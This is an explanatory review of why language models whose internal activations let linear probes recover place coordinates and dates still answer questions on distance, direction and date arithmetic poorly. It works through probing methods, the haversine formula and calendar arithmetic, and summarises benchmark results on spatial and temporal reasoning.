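# Why language models whose activations encode coordinates and dates still reason poorly about space and time

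## What a linear probe recovers and what questions about place and time require

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from a large collection of documents, without being given a map or a calendar. Yet a researcher can take the numbers the model computes as it processes a city's name, apply a simple formula to them, and get the city's approximate latitude and longitude. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) did this in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* with Llama-2-70b, an open model of about 70 billion parameters that Meta released in 2023. On places not used to fit the formula, it accounted for 91.1 per cent of the variation in position (R² = 0.911).

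Knowing where two cities are is not enough to answer a question about the distance or direction between them, which must be calculated from the two positions. Likewise, finding out which of two people died first requires comparing the years of their deaths, and finding the date 45 days after a given date requires adding to it. Language models often answer such questions much less well than a probe score of 0.911 would lead one to expect. How puzzling this is depends on exactly what the probe recovers and how much more calculation the questions require.

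### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is usually one token and a rare name several. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) ran the names that Gurnee and Tegmark had collected through the tokenizer of Pythia, a family of open research models, and found that 97 per cent of them span more than one token, with a median of three. Numbers are also split, and not always at meaningful points. When a prompt gives a position as text, such as "34.0° N, 118.2° W", two neighbouring places may differ in several tokens while two distant ones share many, as Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*. Shared tokens are therefore a poor guide to how close two places are, and the model has to work that out itself.

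The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in Llama-2-7b and 8,192 in Llama-2-70b. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which revises every token's vector based on the tokens before it. A token's vector at a given layer is its activation there. Since information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, the model doesn't have a whole name to work with until the name's last token. At "St.", for example, it cannot yet distinguish St. Peter's Basilica from St. Louis. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore took their activations at the last token.

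A linear probe recovers place and time much more accurately after the model's layers have processed the input. In Llama-2-7b, Barenholtz recovered latitude with an R² of 0.49, longitude with 0.56 and year of death with 0.31 from the last token's vector before the first layer. From a well-chosen later layer, the scores were 0.88 for both coordinates and 0.78 for year of death. Gurnee and Tegmark found that accuracy rose smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levelled off in every model they tried.

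### How the probe works

A linear probe is a formula that turns an activation into a position in space or time. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results, once with weights for latitude and once with weights for longitude (or just once, for a year). The researcher fits these weights by regression on names whose true positions are known, without changing the language model.

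Let A be the table of activations, with one row for each name, let Y be the table of true coordinates or dates, and let W be the weights. Gurnee and Tegmark used ridge regression, which picks the W that makes the following sum as small as possible:

‖Y − AW‖² + α‖W‖²

The left-hand term is the total squared error of the predictions AW. The right-hand term is a penalty on large weights, and α sets how heavily it counts. The minimum has an exact solution:

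Ŵ = (AᵀA + αI)⁻¹AᵀY

where I is the identity matrix. The penalty matters because a probe on Llama-2-70b has 8,192 weights for each coordinate, enough to fit a great many accidents of the particular names in the fitting set. Gurnee and Tegmark tuned α by cross-validation within that set, which means fitting on most of the names and checking on the ones left out. They then scored the probe on a separate test set. If the probe does well there, the quantity is decodable from the activations.

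The score they report most is R², the share of the variance in the true values that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the true value for item i, ŷᵢ the prediction, and ȳ the mean of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1. A probe that predicts the mean for every item scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The score measures error relative to the spread of the true values. A score of 0.911 leaves 8.9 per cent of the variance unexplained. Because variance is a squared quantity, the typical error is the square root of 0.089, or about 30 per cent of the spread, which is a long distance when the places are scattered over the whole world.

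Barenholtz closely reproduced the published probe scores for the smaller Llama-2-7b (0.87 for coordinates and 0.78 for year of death, compared with 0.88 and 0.79), then measured the errors in kilometres and years. The median error was about 760 km for places and 95 years for the deaths of historical figures, which span nearly 2,800 years.

An error in kilometres has a drawback of its own, in that 500 km matters far more on the crowded East Coast of the United States than in Siberia. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore also computed a proximity error. For a given place i, it is the fraction of all the places whose predicted positions lie closer to i's true position than i's own prediction does:

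proximity error of i = (number of items j with |ŷⱼ − yᵢ| < |ŷᵢ − yᵢ|) / n

where n is the number of items. Zero is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5. For Llama-2-70b the average over the world's places was 0.071, meaning that about 7 per cent of the other predictions landed nearer to the target than the right one did.

### What Gurnee and Tegmark found

The study uses six collections of names, three of places and three of people or events, at very different scales. The world collection mixes cities, natural features and buildings whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views over three years. The historical figures died between 1000 BC and AD 2000. The entertainment set holds songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, and the headlines come from the *New York Times* between 2010 and 2020. The scores below are for activations taken 60 per cent of the way through the layers.

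| Collection | Items | Quantity predicted | Llama-2-7b, linear R² | Llama-2-70b, linear R² | Llama-2-70b, nonlinear R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | latitude, longitude | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 29,997 | latitude, longitude | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | latitude, longitude | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
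| Entertainment | 31,321 | release date | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | publication date | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The exception is New York City, where the probe scores poorly. Gurnee and Tegmark expected this because many of the items are obscure (schools, churches, public housing). R² also depends on how spread out the places are. A probe that placed every New York landmark at the landmarks' average position would miss by several kilometres and score 0, while a world probe that misses by hundreds of kilometres scores 0.9.

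The last column shows results from a more flexible probe, a small neural network with 256 hidden units, which can combine the numbers in the activation nonlinearly instead of only weighting and adding them. It gained almost nothing over the linear probe, adding 0.015 on the world's places and doing worse on New York. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as strong evidence that the activations hold position and date in linear form, or at least that a linear probe can recover nearly everything a modest nonlinear one can.

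Putting a question such as "What is the latitude and longitude of" before the name made little or no difference to the probe's score. Putting ten random tokens before the name or writing it in capitals lowered the score. For headlines, reading the activation at a full stop added after the last word raised the score, because the activation there seems to summarize the sentence. So the activation already encodes an approximate position once the model has processed the name, before any question about distance or direction.

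Earlier results were much weaker. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) probed BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, which are small by later standards, and found average errors of 2,500 to 5,000 km. Size and training data explain at least part of the improvement. Larger Llama-2 models scored higher than smaller ones, and the Pythia models, trained on about 300 billion tokens compared with Llama-2's two trillion, did markedly worse than Llama-2.

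Llama-2 is an old model by the end of 2026, and outsiders cannot read the internal activations of the leading commercial systems. They can, however, buy embeddings, the vectors that some companies' models return as a summary of a text. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, used these embeddings without fitting a probe. They took the difference between the embeddings of a few early texts and a few late ones to get a direction, then ranked other texts by how far they lay along it. This recovered a meaningful order in time for American presidential speeches, and geographic structure for places. The test is coarser than a regression on coordinates, but it suggests that the phenomenon extends beyond one family of open models.

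### Why position should be decodable at all

There is a fairly good account of where this structure comes from. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from how often two words occur near each other in text. Suppose that for places, or for years, this depends only on how far apart the two are:

Pᵢⱼ = Pᵢ · Pⱼ · C(distance between i and j)

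Here Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j occur together, Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the probabilities of each word, and C is a function of distance that falls off roughly exponentially for years and months. Karkada and colleagues prove that simple word vectors learned from such counts must vary in waves along the underlying line or map. Along an open stretch of time, the longest wave changes steadily from one end to the other. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, so it can estimate a rough date from that wave and use each shorter wave to sharpen the estimate. They also found the predicted shapes in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of large language models. Calendar months, which repeat, form a circle.

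Part of what a probe reads from a large model is available without the model, as expected if co-occurrence is enough. Barenholtz averaged ready-made word vectors over each name, with no network processing the name, and got an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death on the same collections. Llama-2 does much better, but measuring what the network's own processing adds means comparing a score of 0.9 with a baseline of about 0.5 rather than zero.

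Gurnee and Tegmark wrote that high accuracy on new items shows that the information is linearly decodable, "although this does not imply that the model actually uses these representations". They added that the model might actually use simpler features, which the probe combines into its answer. For example, a model could have a separate yes-or-no feature for each country, and the probe could learn from its training data where the countries are. They tested these possibilities by leaving whole countries out of the probe's training data and by fixing the value of a single "time neuron" by hand, but the results only partly settle the matter.

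### What the questions ask for

If a model does have usable positions and dates, the steps it still needs to reach an answer vary a great deal with the question.

Putting two events in order requires the least computation. If t₁ and t₂ are their dates, the answer is the sign of t₂ − t₁. Dante Alighieri died in 1321 and Carl Sagan in 1996, so the difference is 675, which is positive, and Dante died first. A linear code suits this task well because, when a date is a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, the difference between two dates is the same weighted sum of the difference between two activations. Comparing that result with zero gives the order. With a median error of 95 years in the dates, the subtraction will order Dante and Sagan correctly but be of little help with two people who died a decade apart.

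Deciding which of two cities lies further north requires comparing their latitudes. Comparing longitudes likewise shows which lies further east, except when the cities are on opposite sides of the 180th meridian, where longitude jumps from +180 to −180 and the sign of the difference gives the wrong direction.

Distance is another matter. The shortest route between two points on a sphere runs along a great circle, a circle whose centre is the centre of the Earth. With φ for latitude, λ for longitude, Δ for the difference between the two places and R for the Earth's radius of 6,371 km (a different R from the one in R²), its length is

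d = 2R · arcsin √[ sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ · cos φ₂ · sin²(Δλ/2) ]

This is the haversine formula. *GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026), a benchmark of 57,800 questions on coordinates and geography, uses it to compute the correct answers to its distance questions. Treating the Earth as a sphere introduces an error of at most about half a per cent for most distances.

San Diego is at 32.72° N, 117.16° W, and Reno is at 39.53° N, 119.81° W, so their latitudes differ by 6.81 degrees and their longitudes by 2.65. The first term under the root is 0.003528 and the second is 0.000347, which add up to 0.003875. The square root is 0.06225, its arcsine is 0.06229 radians, and twice that times 6,371 km is about 794 km. A rougher method shows what the formula does. A degree of latitude is about 111 km everywhere, while a degree of longitude shrinks towards the poles and is about 90 km midway between these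 two cities. Reno is therefore about 757 km north and 238 km west of San Diego, and Pythagoras's theorem again gives 794 km.

The compass bearing at the start of the same route is

θ = atan2( sin Δλ · cos φ₂ , cos φ₁ · sin φ₂ − sin φ₁ · cos φ₂ · cos Δλ )

where atan2 turns an eastward and a northward component into an angle, measured clockwise from north. For San Diego to Reno the eastward component is −0.0357 and the northward one 0.1190. The angle is −16.7 degrees, or about 343 degrees once one adds a full turn to make it positive. That is north-northwest. It surprises many people, since most of Nevada lies to the east of California. How a test scores the answer depends on how finely it divides the compass: Truong and colleagues use eight sectors of 45 degrees each, under which 343 degrees counts as plain north, and a bearing only six degrees smaller would count as northwest.

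Adding days to a date can take several steps because people write dates as day, month and year, and months have unequal lengths. On a continuous count of days, one would just add n. To add n days to day D of a month with L days, one first computes D + n. If the total is no greater than L, it is the new day. Otherwise one subtracts L, moves to the next month (and, after December, the next year), and checks again with the new month's length. For 20 February 2024 plus 15 days, the total is 35. February has 29 days in 2024, because the year is divisible by four and is not a century year, so subtracting 29 gives 6 March. In 2023 the answer would have been 7 March. Adding 45 days to 20 February 2024 requires two subtractions, for February and March, and gives 5 April.

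The circle of months that Karkada and colleagues describe could help a model with one part of date arithmetic, counting months. Moving five twelfths of the way around the circle from November leads to April, with no special rule for the end of the year. The circle alone does not encode how many days each month has or which years are leap years.

### Where a linear readout stops

Ordering needs a subtraction and a check of the sign of the result. Distance, bearing and date addition need steps that no weighted sum can perform. In date addition, the answer depends on whether a total has passed a limit that changes with the month and year. A bearing depends on the ratio of two components, so doubling both leaves it unchanged, and it jumps from 359 degrees back to 0.

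Even on a flat map, no linear formula can give the distance between every two places. Suppose a·x₁ + b·x₂ + c gave the distance between any two positions x₁ and x₂. It would have to equal zero whenever the positions coincide, so b = −a and c = 0, which leaves a·(x₁ − x₂). Swapping the two places reverses the sign of this expression, but the distance from Reno to San Diego is the same as the distance from San Diego to Reno. The formula would therefore have to give zero for every pair of places.

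An experiment by Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, shows the same thing in a working model. They invented a map of 100 by 100 km with 1,024 places on it and trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on sentences that stated the distance and direction between pairs of places, without ever giving coordinates. A linear probe could then read the coordinates of a place from its activation with an R² of 0.97 for the east–west position and 0.99 for the north–south one. When the researchers joined the activations of two places end to end and asked a linear probe for the distance between them, the R² dropped to 0.20, with an average error of almost 18 km. A nonlinear probe on the same pairs scored 1.00 and missed by less than 1 km on average. For direction the average errors were 52 degrees with the linear probe and 3.5 with the nonlinear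 one. (An activation holds more than two coordinates, which may be why the linear probe did better than nothing on distance.)

The Qwen model itself did not have this problem. Its distance estimates for pairs not seen in training had an average error of 0.11 per cent. Unlike a general model asked about San Diego and Reno, it had been trained on a very large number of worked distances on one small map, but its results show that even a network of half a billion parameters can learn the nonlinear step. Good coordinates can therefore occur with poor answers about distance, but do not have to.

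Four things could explain why general-purpose models often reason poorly about space and time even when a probe can recover coordinates and dates from their activations. First, the probe's score and the model's score on questions may not be comparable, because an R² near 0.9 leaves errors large enough to make many answers wrong, and the questions also test something the probe does not measure. Second, the probe may recover a quantity that the model does not use. Third, the model may use the quantity but fail at the calculation. Fourth, the model may answer from separate associations about particular places and dates, without a shared map or timeline.

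## How well models answer questions about distance and direction

Llama-2-70b, the model behind the probe score of 0.911, got some simple questions about directions wrong every time. Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf (2024) tested it in late 2023, along with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models*. They named two cities, asked for the intercardinal direction from one to the other (northeast, northwest, southeast or southwest) and told the model to reply with only the direction. The model therefore had to supply both cities' positions itself and answer without written working. The researchers asked about each of 14 pairs of cities ten times, starting afresh each time. Random guessing among the four directions would be right 25 per cent of the time.

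### Hierarchical bias in people and in models

The idea for the test came from a 1978 experiment in which the psychologists Stevens and Coupe asked people in San Diego to show from memory which way Reno lies, by drawing a line on a circle with north marked at the top. Most drew the line to the northeast, although Reno lies to the northwest. Stevens and Coupe argued that people remember how states lie relative to each other and use that to work out the direction between cities, rather than remembering the direction between every pair of cities. In their view, the participants put Reno east of San Diego because most of Nevada is east of California. This tendency to judge the relation between two places by the relation between the states or countries that contain them is called hierarchical bias.

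Fulman and colleagues chose seven pairs of cities where this kind of shortcut gives a wrong answer and seven where it doesn't. Two of the bias-prone pairs join Europe and North America. People tend to picture the two continents side by side, so southern Europe seems further south than the northern United States, though it is often slightly further north. The table gives the number of correct answers out of ten.

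| From – to | Bias-prone | Correct answer | Usual wrong answer | Llama-2-70b | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilmington – Philadelphia | yes | northeast | northwest | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| San Diego – Reno | yes | northwest | northeast | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Memphis – Milwaukee | yes | northeast | northwest | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Tijuana – San Antonio | yes | southeast | northeast | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Portland – Toronto | yes | southeast | northeast | 0 | 0 | 0 |
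| Monaco – Chicago | yes | southwest | northwest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rome – Philadelphia | yes | southwest | northwest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dallas – San Antonio | no | southwest | none | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| San Antonio – Houston | no | northeast | southeast | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Minneapolis – Chicago | no | southeast | none | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Santo Domingo – Miami | no | northwest | none | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Havana – Philadelphia | no | northeast | northwest | 8 | 0 | 10 |
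| New York – Quito | no | southwest | southeast | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Lisbon – New York | no | northwest | none | 10 | 10 | 10 |

On the bias-prone pairs, Llama-2 was right 7.1 per cent of the time, GPT-3.5 15.7 per cent and GPT-4 32.9 per cent. On the other pairs, they scored 88.6, 85.7 and 85.7 per cent. Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 did worse on the bias-prone pairs than random guessing would have, so their errors followed a pattern. All five of Llama-2's correct answers on these pairs came from one pair, Wilmington and Philadelphia.

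For six of the seven bias-prone pairs, most wrong answers included the main compass point nearest to the true direction. For example, the models almost always put Toronto east of Portland, Oregon, and it is well over 3,000 km to the east. They got the small north–south difference wrong. Toronto is at 43.7° N and Portland at 45.5° N, so Toronto is further south, although Canada as a whole is north of the United States. Stevens and Coupe had found that people make the same mistake.

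Fulman and colleagues also noticed that the models could recall accurate coordinates when asked for them, but "did not seem to utilize this information" when answering questions. GPT-4 printed the correct coordinates of Portland and Toronto and still got the direction wrong. Of the study's observations, this one bears most directly on why models with good probe scores give poor answers. But it is a remark in the discussion, and the paper doesn't report how often this happened or how accurate the coordinates were.

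### How much the 14 questions can show

Each model gave 140 answers, but repeating the questions added little information. In 35 of the 42 combinations of model and question, all ten answers were right or all ten were wrong. Each percentage is therefore in effect an average over seven questions, and one question can move it by 14 points. For example, GPT-4 failed on New York and Quito, a pair the other two models got right every time.

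The bias-prone directions are also closer to a main compass point, about 12 degrees away on average compared with 19 for the rest, which makes them harder to classify whatever the cause of the errors. This closeness can't fully explain the errors, because Lisbon to New York is only 2 degrees off due west and all three models answered it perfectly. In that case, though, the popular picture of Europe and America gives the right answer.

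Three of the answers that Fulman and colleagues counted as correct depend on how direction is defined. They compared the cities' positions on an ordinary map, where the city with the lower latitude is to the south, but the shortest route over the globe can start in a different direction. The initial great-circle bearing is about 78 degrees from Portland to Toronto, slightly north of east, and about 301 and 305 degrees from Rome to Philadelphia and from Monaco to Chicago, both northwest. By that definition, the models' usual answers to these three questions were right. The models were probably not calculating great circles, because all three also did badly on Tijuana and San Antonio, where both definitions give southeast. Without the three pairs, Llama-2 scores 12.5 per cent on the bias-prone questions, GPT-3.5 27.5 and GPT-4 57.5. The gap narrows for GPT-4 but remains large for all three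 models.

Gurnee and Tegmark may also not have probed the same model that Fulman and colleagues used. Meta released Llama-2-70b in a base version, trained only to continue text, and a chat version, trained further on conversations, and Fulman and colleagues do not specify which one they used. The two versions share most of their training, so this is still the closest available comparison between a probe score and answers from one model, but it is not an exact match.

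### Stated coordinates and distances

Questions that offer four directions to choose from give little idea of how far off a model is. In *Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?*, Bhandari, Anastasopoulos and Pfoser (2023) asked models for numbers instead. They tested LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama-2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters; Alpaca, a version of the smaller LLaMA trained to follow instructions; and OPT, an older family of similar size.

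Bhandari and colleagues first had the models complete sentences such as "The geo-coordinates of Kathmandu are" for 3,527 cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. LLaMA-13B gave coordinates for 89 per cent of the cities, with a mean error of 864 km. When the sentence began with "The latitude and longitude of", the error fell to 386 km, but the model gave coordinates for only 31 per cent of the cities. Putting three completed examples before the sentence raised the answer rate to 99 per cent and the error to 1,069 km with the first wording and 1,634 km with the second. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that the model tends to give no coordinates for cities it has little information about, unless examples more or less force it to. With examples, OPT-13B's error was more than 6,000 km.

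The coordinates a model states therefore depend on how the request is worded and on which cities the model answers for. Even so, LLaMA's errors are of the same order as the 760 km error that Barenholtz measured with a probe on Llama-2-7b. This comparison is rough because the models and places differ, and one figure is a mean and the other a median.

Bhandari and colleagues took 93 cities in the contiguous United States and had LLaMA-13B complete a sentence giving the distance in kilometres between each pair. The model's answers correlated at 0.92 with the true distances, so it could evidently distinguish long distances from short ones. However, the correlation does not show whether each answer was accurate, because it would be the same if every answer were doubled.

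They then checked whether the distances fitted together on a map, using multidimensional scaling. This method starts from a table of distances, with no coordinates, and looks for positions on a plane whose distances from one another match the table as closely as possible. If dᵢⱼ is the stated distance between cities i and j, and xᵢ and xⱼ are their positions on the plane, it makes this sum as small as it can:

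Σ (dᵢⱼ − |xᵢ − xⱼ|)²

The resulting map may be upside down or mirrored, since rotating or flipping it doesn't change the distances. Bhandari and colleagues therefore treated one city as unknown and used the true coordinates of the other 92 to rotate, scale and shift the map into place. They took the unknown city's position on the adjusted map as the prediction, and repeated this for each of the 93 cities.

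| Distances used to build the map | Mean error, whole contiguous US | Mean error, within one census division |
|---|---|---|
| True distances | 190 km | 57 km |
| Distances stated by LLaMA-13B | 347 km | 177 km |
| How often the model named one city as "near" the other | 751 km | 329 km |
| How often the two cities share a sentence in web text | 1,237 km | 426 km |
| Random | 1,440 km | 483 km |

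The procedure is imperfect even with true distances, and the map made from the model's distances is much closer to that limit than to random placement. It is also far better than a map based on how often two cities appear in the same sentence. However, each city's position depends on 92 distances, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel, and the map can be fairly good even when individual distances are inaccurate.

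A larger model from the same year did misjudge individual distances. In *DistRAG*, Schneider and O'Sullivan (2025) asked the June 2023 version of GPT-4 20 questions about the distance between two Australian towns. The mean squared error was 101,000 square kilometres, whose square root gives a typical error of about 318 km. For another 20 questions, about the distance from a town to its closest city, the typical error was about 175 km. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, but the errors were spread fairly evenly from under 100 km to more than 700 km.

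### Newer models and less familiar places

Recall of positions has improved much since then, at least for famous places. According to *The World As Large Language Models See It* (2025), the coordinates that GPT-4o gave for one landmark were on average about 214 m too far north and 39 m too far east. Among open models, larger ones do much better. In *GeoBenchLLM*, Ferreira Rodrigues, Radouane and colleagues (2026) asked models 87 questions whose answers are coordinates and counted an answer as correct if it fell within a set radius of the true position. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, got 1 per cent right without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-8B got 39 per cent, and GPT-OSS-120B, with limited reasoning, got 72 per cent.

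The same models improved less on 181 yes/no questions about geography, scoring 51, 64 and 73 per cent, where guessing gives about 50 per cent. The questions cover more than direction and distance, so the comparison is rough, but a model that can state many positions correctly may still get only about three in four simple questions right.

The broadest recent results on direction between cities come from part of GPSBench. Truong and colleagues gave 14 models only the names of two cities on the same continent, 200 to 3,000 km apart, and had them choose between north, south, east and west. Mean accuracy was 51.8 per cent, about twice the 25 per cent expected by chance. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored highest with 87.2 per cent, and GPT-4.1 came second with 64.8. GPT-5.1 scored 58.5 per cent and Qwen3-8B 35.1. The models' reasoning was turned off or down where possible, so these are close to direct answers.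 In 2026, Truong and colleagues also gave models an extended, 22-question version of Fulman and colleagues' test. From names alone, the models answered 70 per cent of the questions about hierarchical bias correctly, and 50 per cent of those about the alignment of continents.

Scores are much lower when the places are obscure. *GeoBenchmark* (Abayomi-Alli, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on 39,378 direct questions built from 809 electoral wards in English cities and towns. A typical question is whether Dodworth is east of Stockbridge. On three-option questions about a single compass direction, where chance is 33.3 per cent, Llama was right 34 to 38 per cent of the time and Mistral 33 to 36 per cent. On yes/no questions about direction, where chance is 50 per cent, Llama scored 51 to 52 per cent and Mistral 49 to 61 per cent.

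Both models did better on distance, which the questions grouped into broad classes from "near" (up to 5 km) to "distant" (over 80 km). Llama chose the correct ward from three options 48 to 54 per cent of the time. Both models did best on topology, meaning whether one area contains or borders another. Llama scored 58 and 64 per cent on the multiple-choice topology questions. Some of the scores reflect a tendency to favour certain answers. Llama answered no to three quarters of the yes/no questions and picked the first option in more than half of the multiple-choice ones, although the correct answers were evenly spread.

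The near-chance results on direction cannot be attributed to poor reasoning alone, because the test does not check whether the models can locate the wards. A model of 7 or 8 billion parameters may have only imprecise information about where Dodworth is, and no reasoning could make up for that.

*MultiGlobeQA* (Böckling, Nosova and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models on places in 201 countries and territories, from administrative regions to cafés. The main results come from 4,979 of its 46,060 questions. Distances counted as correct if they were within 5 per cent of the true value, or within a small fixed margin for short ones. Without tools or supplied facts, Gemini-3-Flash got 22.7 per cent of the questions right, less than the 28.8 per cent it would have scored by always giving the most common answer for each type of question. The three open models, from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3 families,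 scored between 2.0 and 4.8 per cent, partly because they often declined to answer. Qwen3.5-35B, for example, answered only 7 per cent of the questions and was right on 31 per cent of those.

Gemini-3-Flash's score varied widely with the kind of question. It got 75.2 per cent on which administrative area contains which, 58.1 on topology and 36.6 on direction. Böckling and colleagues point out that texts often state which region a town belongs to, whereas a model has to compute most of the other answers from the shapes and positions of the places. All four models also scored higher on rich countries than on poor ones, by 1.0 to 5.8 percentage points, which fits with uneven knowledge of where things are.

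### Street-level questions in late 2026

*LimoBench* (Choudhary, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests the newest models at a much finer scale, with 82 questions about West Lafayette, a small city in Indiana. The main scores come from the 70 questions, ten for each of seven tasks, that refer to places by their ordinary names or coordinates. The tasks include giving a building's coordinates to within 50 m, the length of a route by road or path to within 1 per cent, and the direction from one place to another on an eight-point compass. Claude Opus 5.5 did best without tools, scoring 12.0 per cent. GPT-6 Sol scored 11.5 per cent, Gemini 3.8 Flash 9.4 and GPT-6 Luna 3.1. No model exceeded 13.3 per cent on coordinates or route lengths.

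Direction was the only task on which models regularly got exact answers. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 40 per cent and GPT-6 Luna scored 20 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. These figures are rough because each task had ten questions, each asked three times.

Such low scores are weak evidence of how the same models would do on San Diego and Reno. The whole area measures 5.8 by 4.9 km, so an error of a few hundred metres in the position of a building can change its direction from another. In a small check covering four cities, Choudhary and colleagues found that GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash misplaced things by hundreds of metres to several kilometres, generally by less in Chicago and New York than in West Lafayette and Indianapolis. Errors that are small on the scale of a country can therefore ruin answers about streets. Route lengths also depend on the road network, so even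 perfect coordinates for the two ends would not be enough to work them out.

| Test of direction from place names | Places | Chance | Model | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues | cities on one continent | 25% | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 87.2% |
| | | | GPT-5.1 | 58.5% |
| | | | Qwen3-8B | 35.1% |
| Abayomi-Alli and colleagues, multiple choice | English wards | 33.3% | Llama-3.1-8B | 34–38% |
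| | | | Mistral-7B | 33–36% |
| Choudhary and colleagues | places within one small city | 12.5% | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40% |
| | | | GPT-6 Luna | 20% |

Step-by-step reasoning made little difference in these tests when the model had to supply the positions itself. It raised Gemini-3-Flash's overall score in Böckling and colleagues' test from 22.7 to 24.6 per cent, and more reasoning effort raised GPT-6 Luna's score in the West Lafayette test from 3.1 to 4.3 per cent. With map data and tools to search and measure it, GPT-6 Luna scored 99.3 per cent, so the model could interpret the questions.

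When questions give only place names, models now do best at saying which region contains a place and at giving the coordinates of well-known places. They are less reliable on the broad direction between two cities, where scores vary widely from model to model. Without tools, they still do poorly on exact distances and anything at street level. The strongest models of late 2026 seem to have no published scores on ordinary questions about the distance or direction between large cities, which are the questions that would allow the fairest comparison with the probing results.

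## How well models order events and calculate with dates

Questions about time test three different abilities, which benchmarks often mix together. The first is recalling when something happened, such as the year Dante died. The second is ordering two events or finding the time between them, such as Dante's death and Carl Sagan's. The third is calendar arithmetic, such as adding 45 days to 20 February 2024, which requires no knowledge of history because the question supplies the date. A probe for year of death measures something close to recall, so a model could recall those years as accurately as the probe decodes them and still fail at calendar arithmetic.

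Benchmarks such as TimeBench (2023) and DateLogicQA (2024) found weaknesses in how models order events and calculate with dates, but the models they tested are now old. The scores below come from work published in 2025 and 2026.

### Recalling dates

*A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) asked models for the dates of events listed on Wikipedia's pages about individual years. Llama 3.1 gave the right year for 53 per cent of them. Most of its other answers were fairly close, though the worst was more than 300 years out, and its wrong dates tended to be too recent. Accuracy fell by 27 per cent or more when the answer had to be right to the day instead of the year.

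Newer models have little room to improve on questions about the ages of well-known people. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna recognized 93 to 99 per cent of a sample of public figures. For the figures they recognized, their answers about age agreed with Wikidata 97 to 99 per cent of the time. A celebrity's age is easier to recall than the date of an arbitrary event, so comparing these results with those for event dates doesn't show how much recall has improved.

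### Putting events in order

A model that puts events in the wrong order may not know when they happened. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, ruled this out by asking GPT-4.1 for the year of each event and discarding those it got wrong. They kept 100 events, one for each year of the twentieth century, so the years GPT-4.1 had given were enough to determine their order. They then gave it shuffled lists to sort, 20 of each length.

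The table shows how often models put the whole list in the right order. It also gives Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, and the share of correctly ordered pairs calculated from τ.

| Events in the list | Whole list correct | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 0.88 | 94% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.88 | 94% |
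| 20 | 0% | 0.87 | 93.5% |
| 50 | 0% | 0.81 | 90.5% |
| 100 | 0% | 0.66 | 83% |

Up to 20 events, the steep fall in the first column of scores is roughly what a small, steady error rate would produce. Five events form 10 pairs and ten events form 45. If each pair had an independent 6 per cent chance of being wrong, all the pairs would be right in 54 per cent of the five-event lists and 6 per cent of the ten-event lists, close to the 45 and 10 per cent that GPT-4.1 achieved. (Errors in pairs from the same list are not independent, so this is only a rough check.) The perfect score on two-event lists is consistent with this, because a model with a 6 per cent error rate would still get all 20 pairs right almost 30 per cent of the time. The share of correct pairs drops much only on the longest lists.

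Spacing the events more widely helped a little. When most of them were 50 to 200 years apart, GPT-4.1 perfectly sorted 55 per cent of the five-event lists and 20 per cent of the ten-event lists, but none of the lists with 15 or more events.

With American presidents, however, GPT-4.1 did better on the full list than on parts of it. τ was about 0.93 for random selections of 10 to 25 presidents and 1.00 for all 43. In 95 per cent of the full-length trials, GPT-4.1 also added presidents who were not in the prompt. These can only have been Grover Cleveland and Donald Trump, whom the researchers had left out because they served non-consecutive terms. GPT-4.1 seems to have reproduced a memorised list, which doesn't require comparing dates. GPT-5 made the same kinds of error as GPT-4.1 at minimal reasoning effort, and none at medium or high effort.

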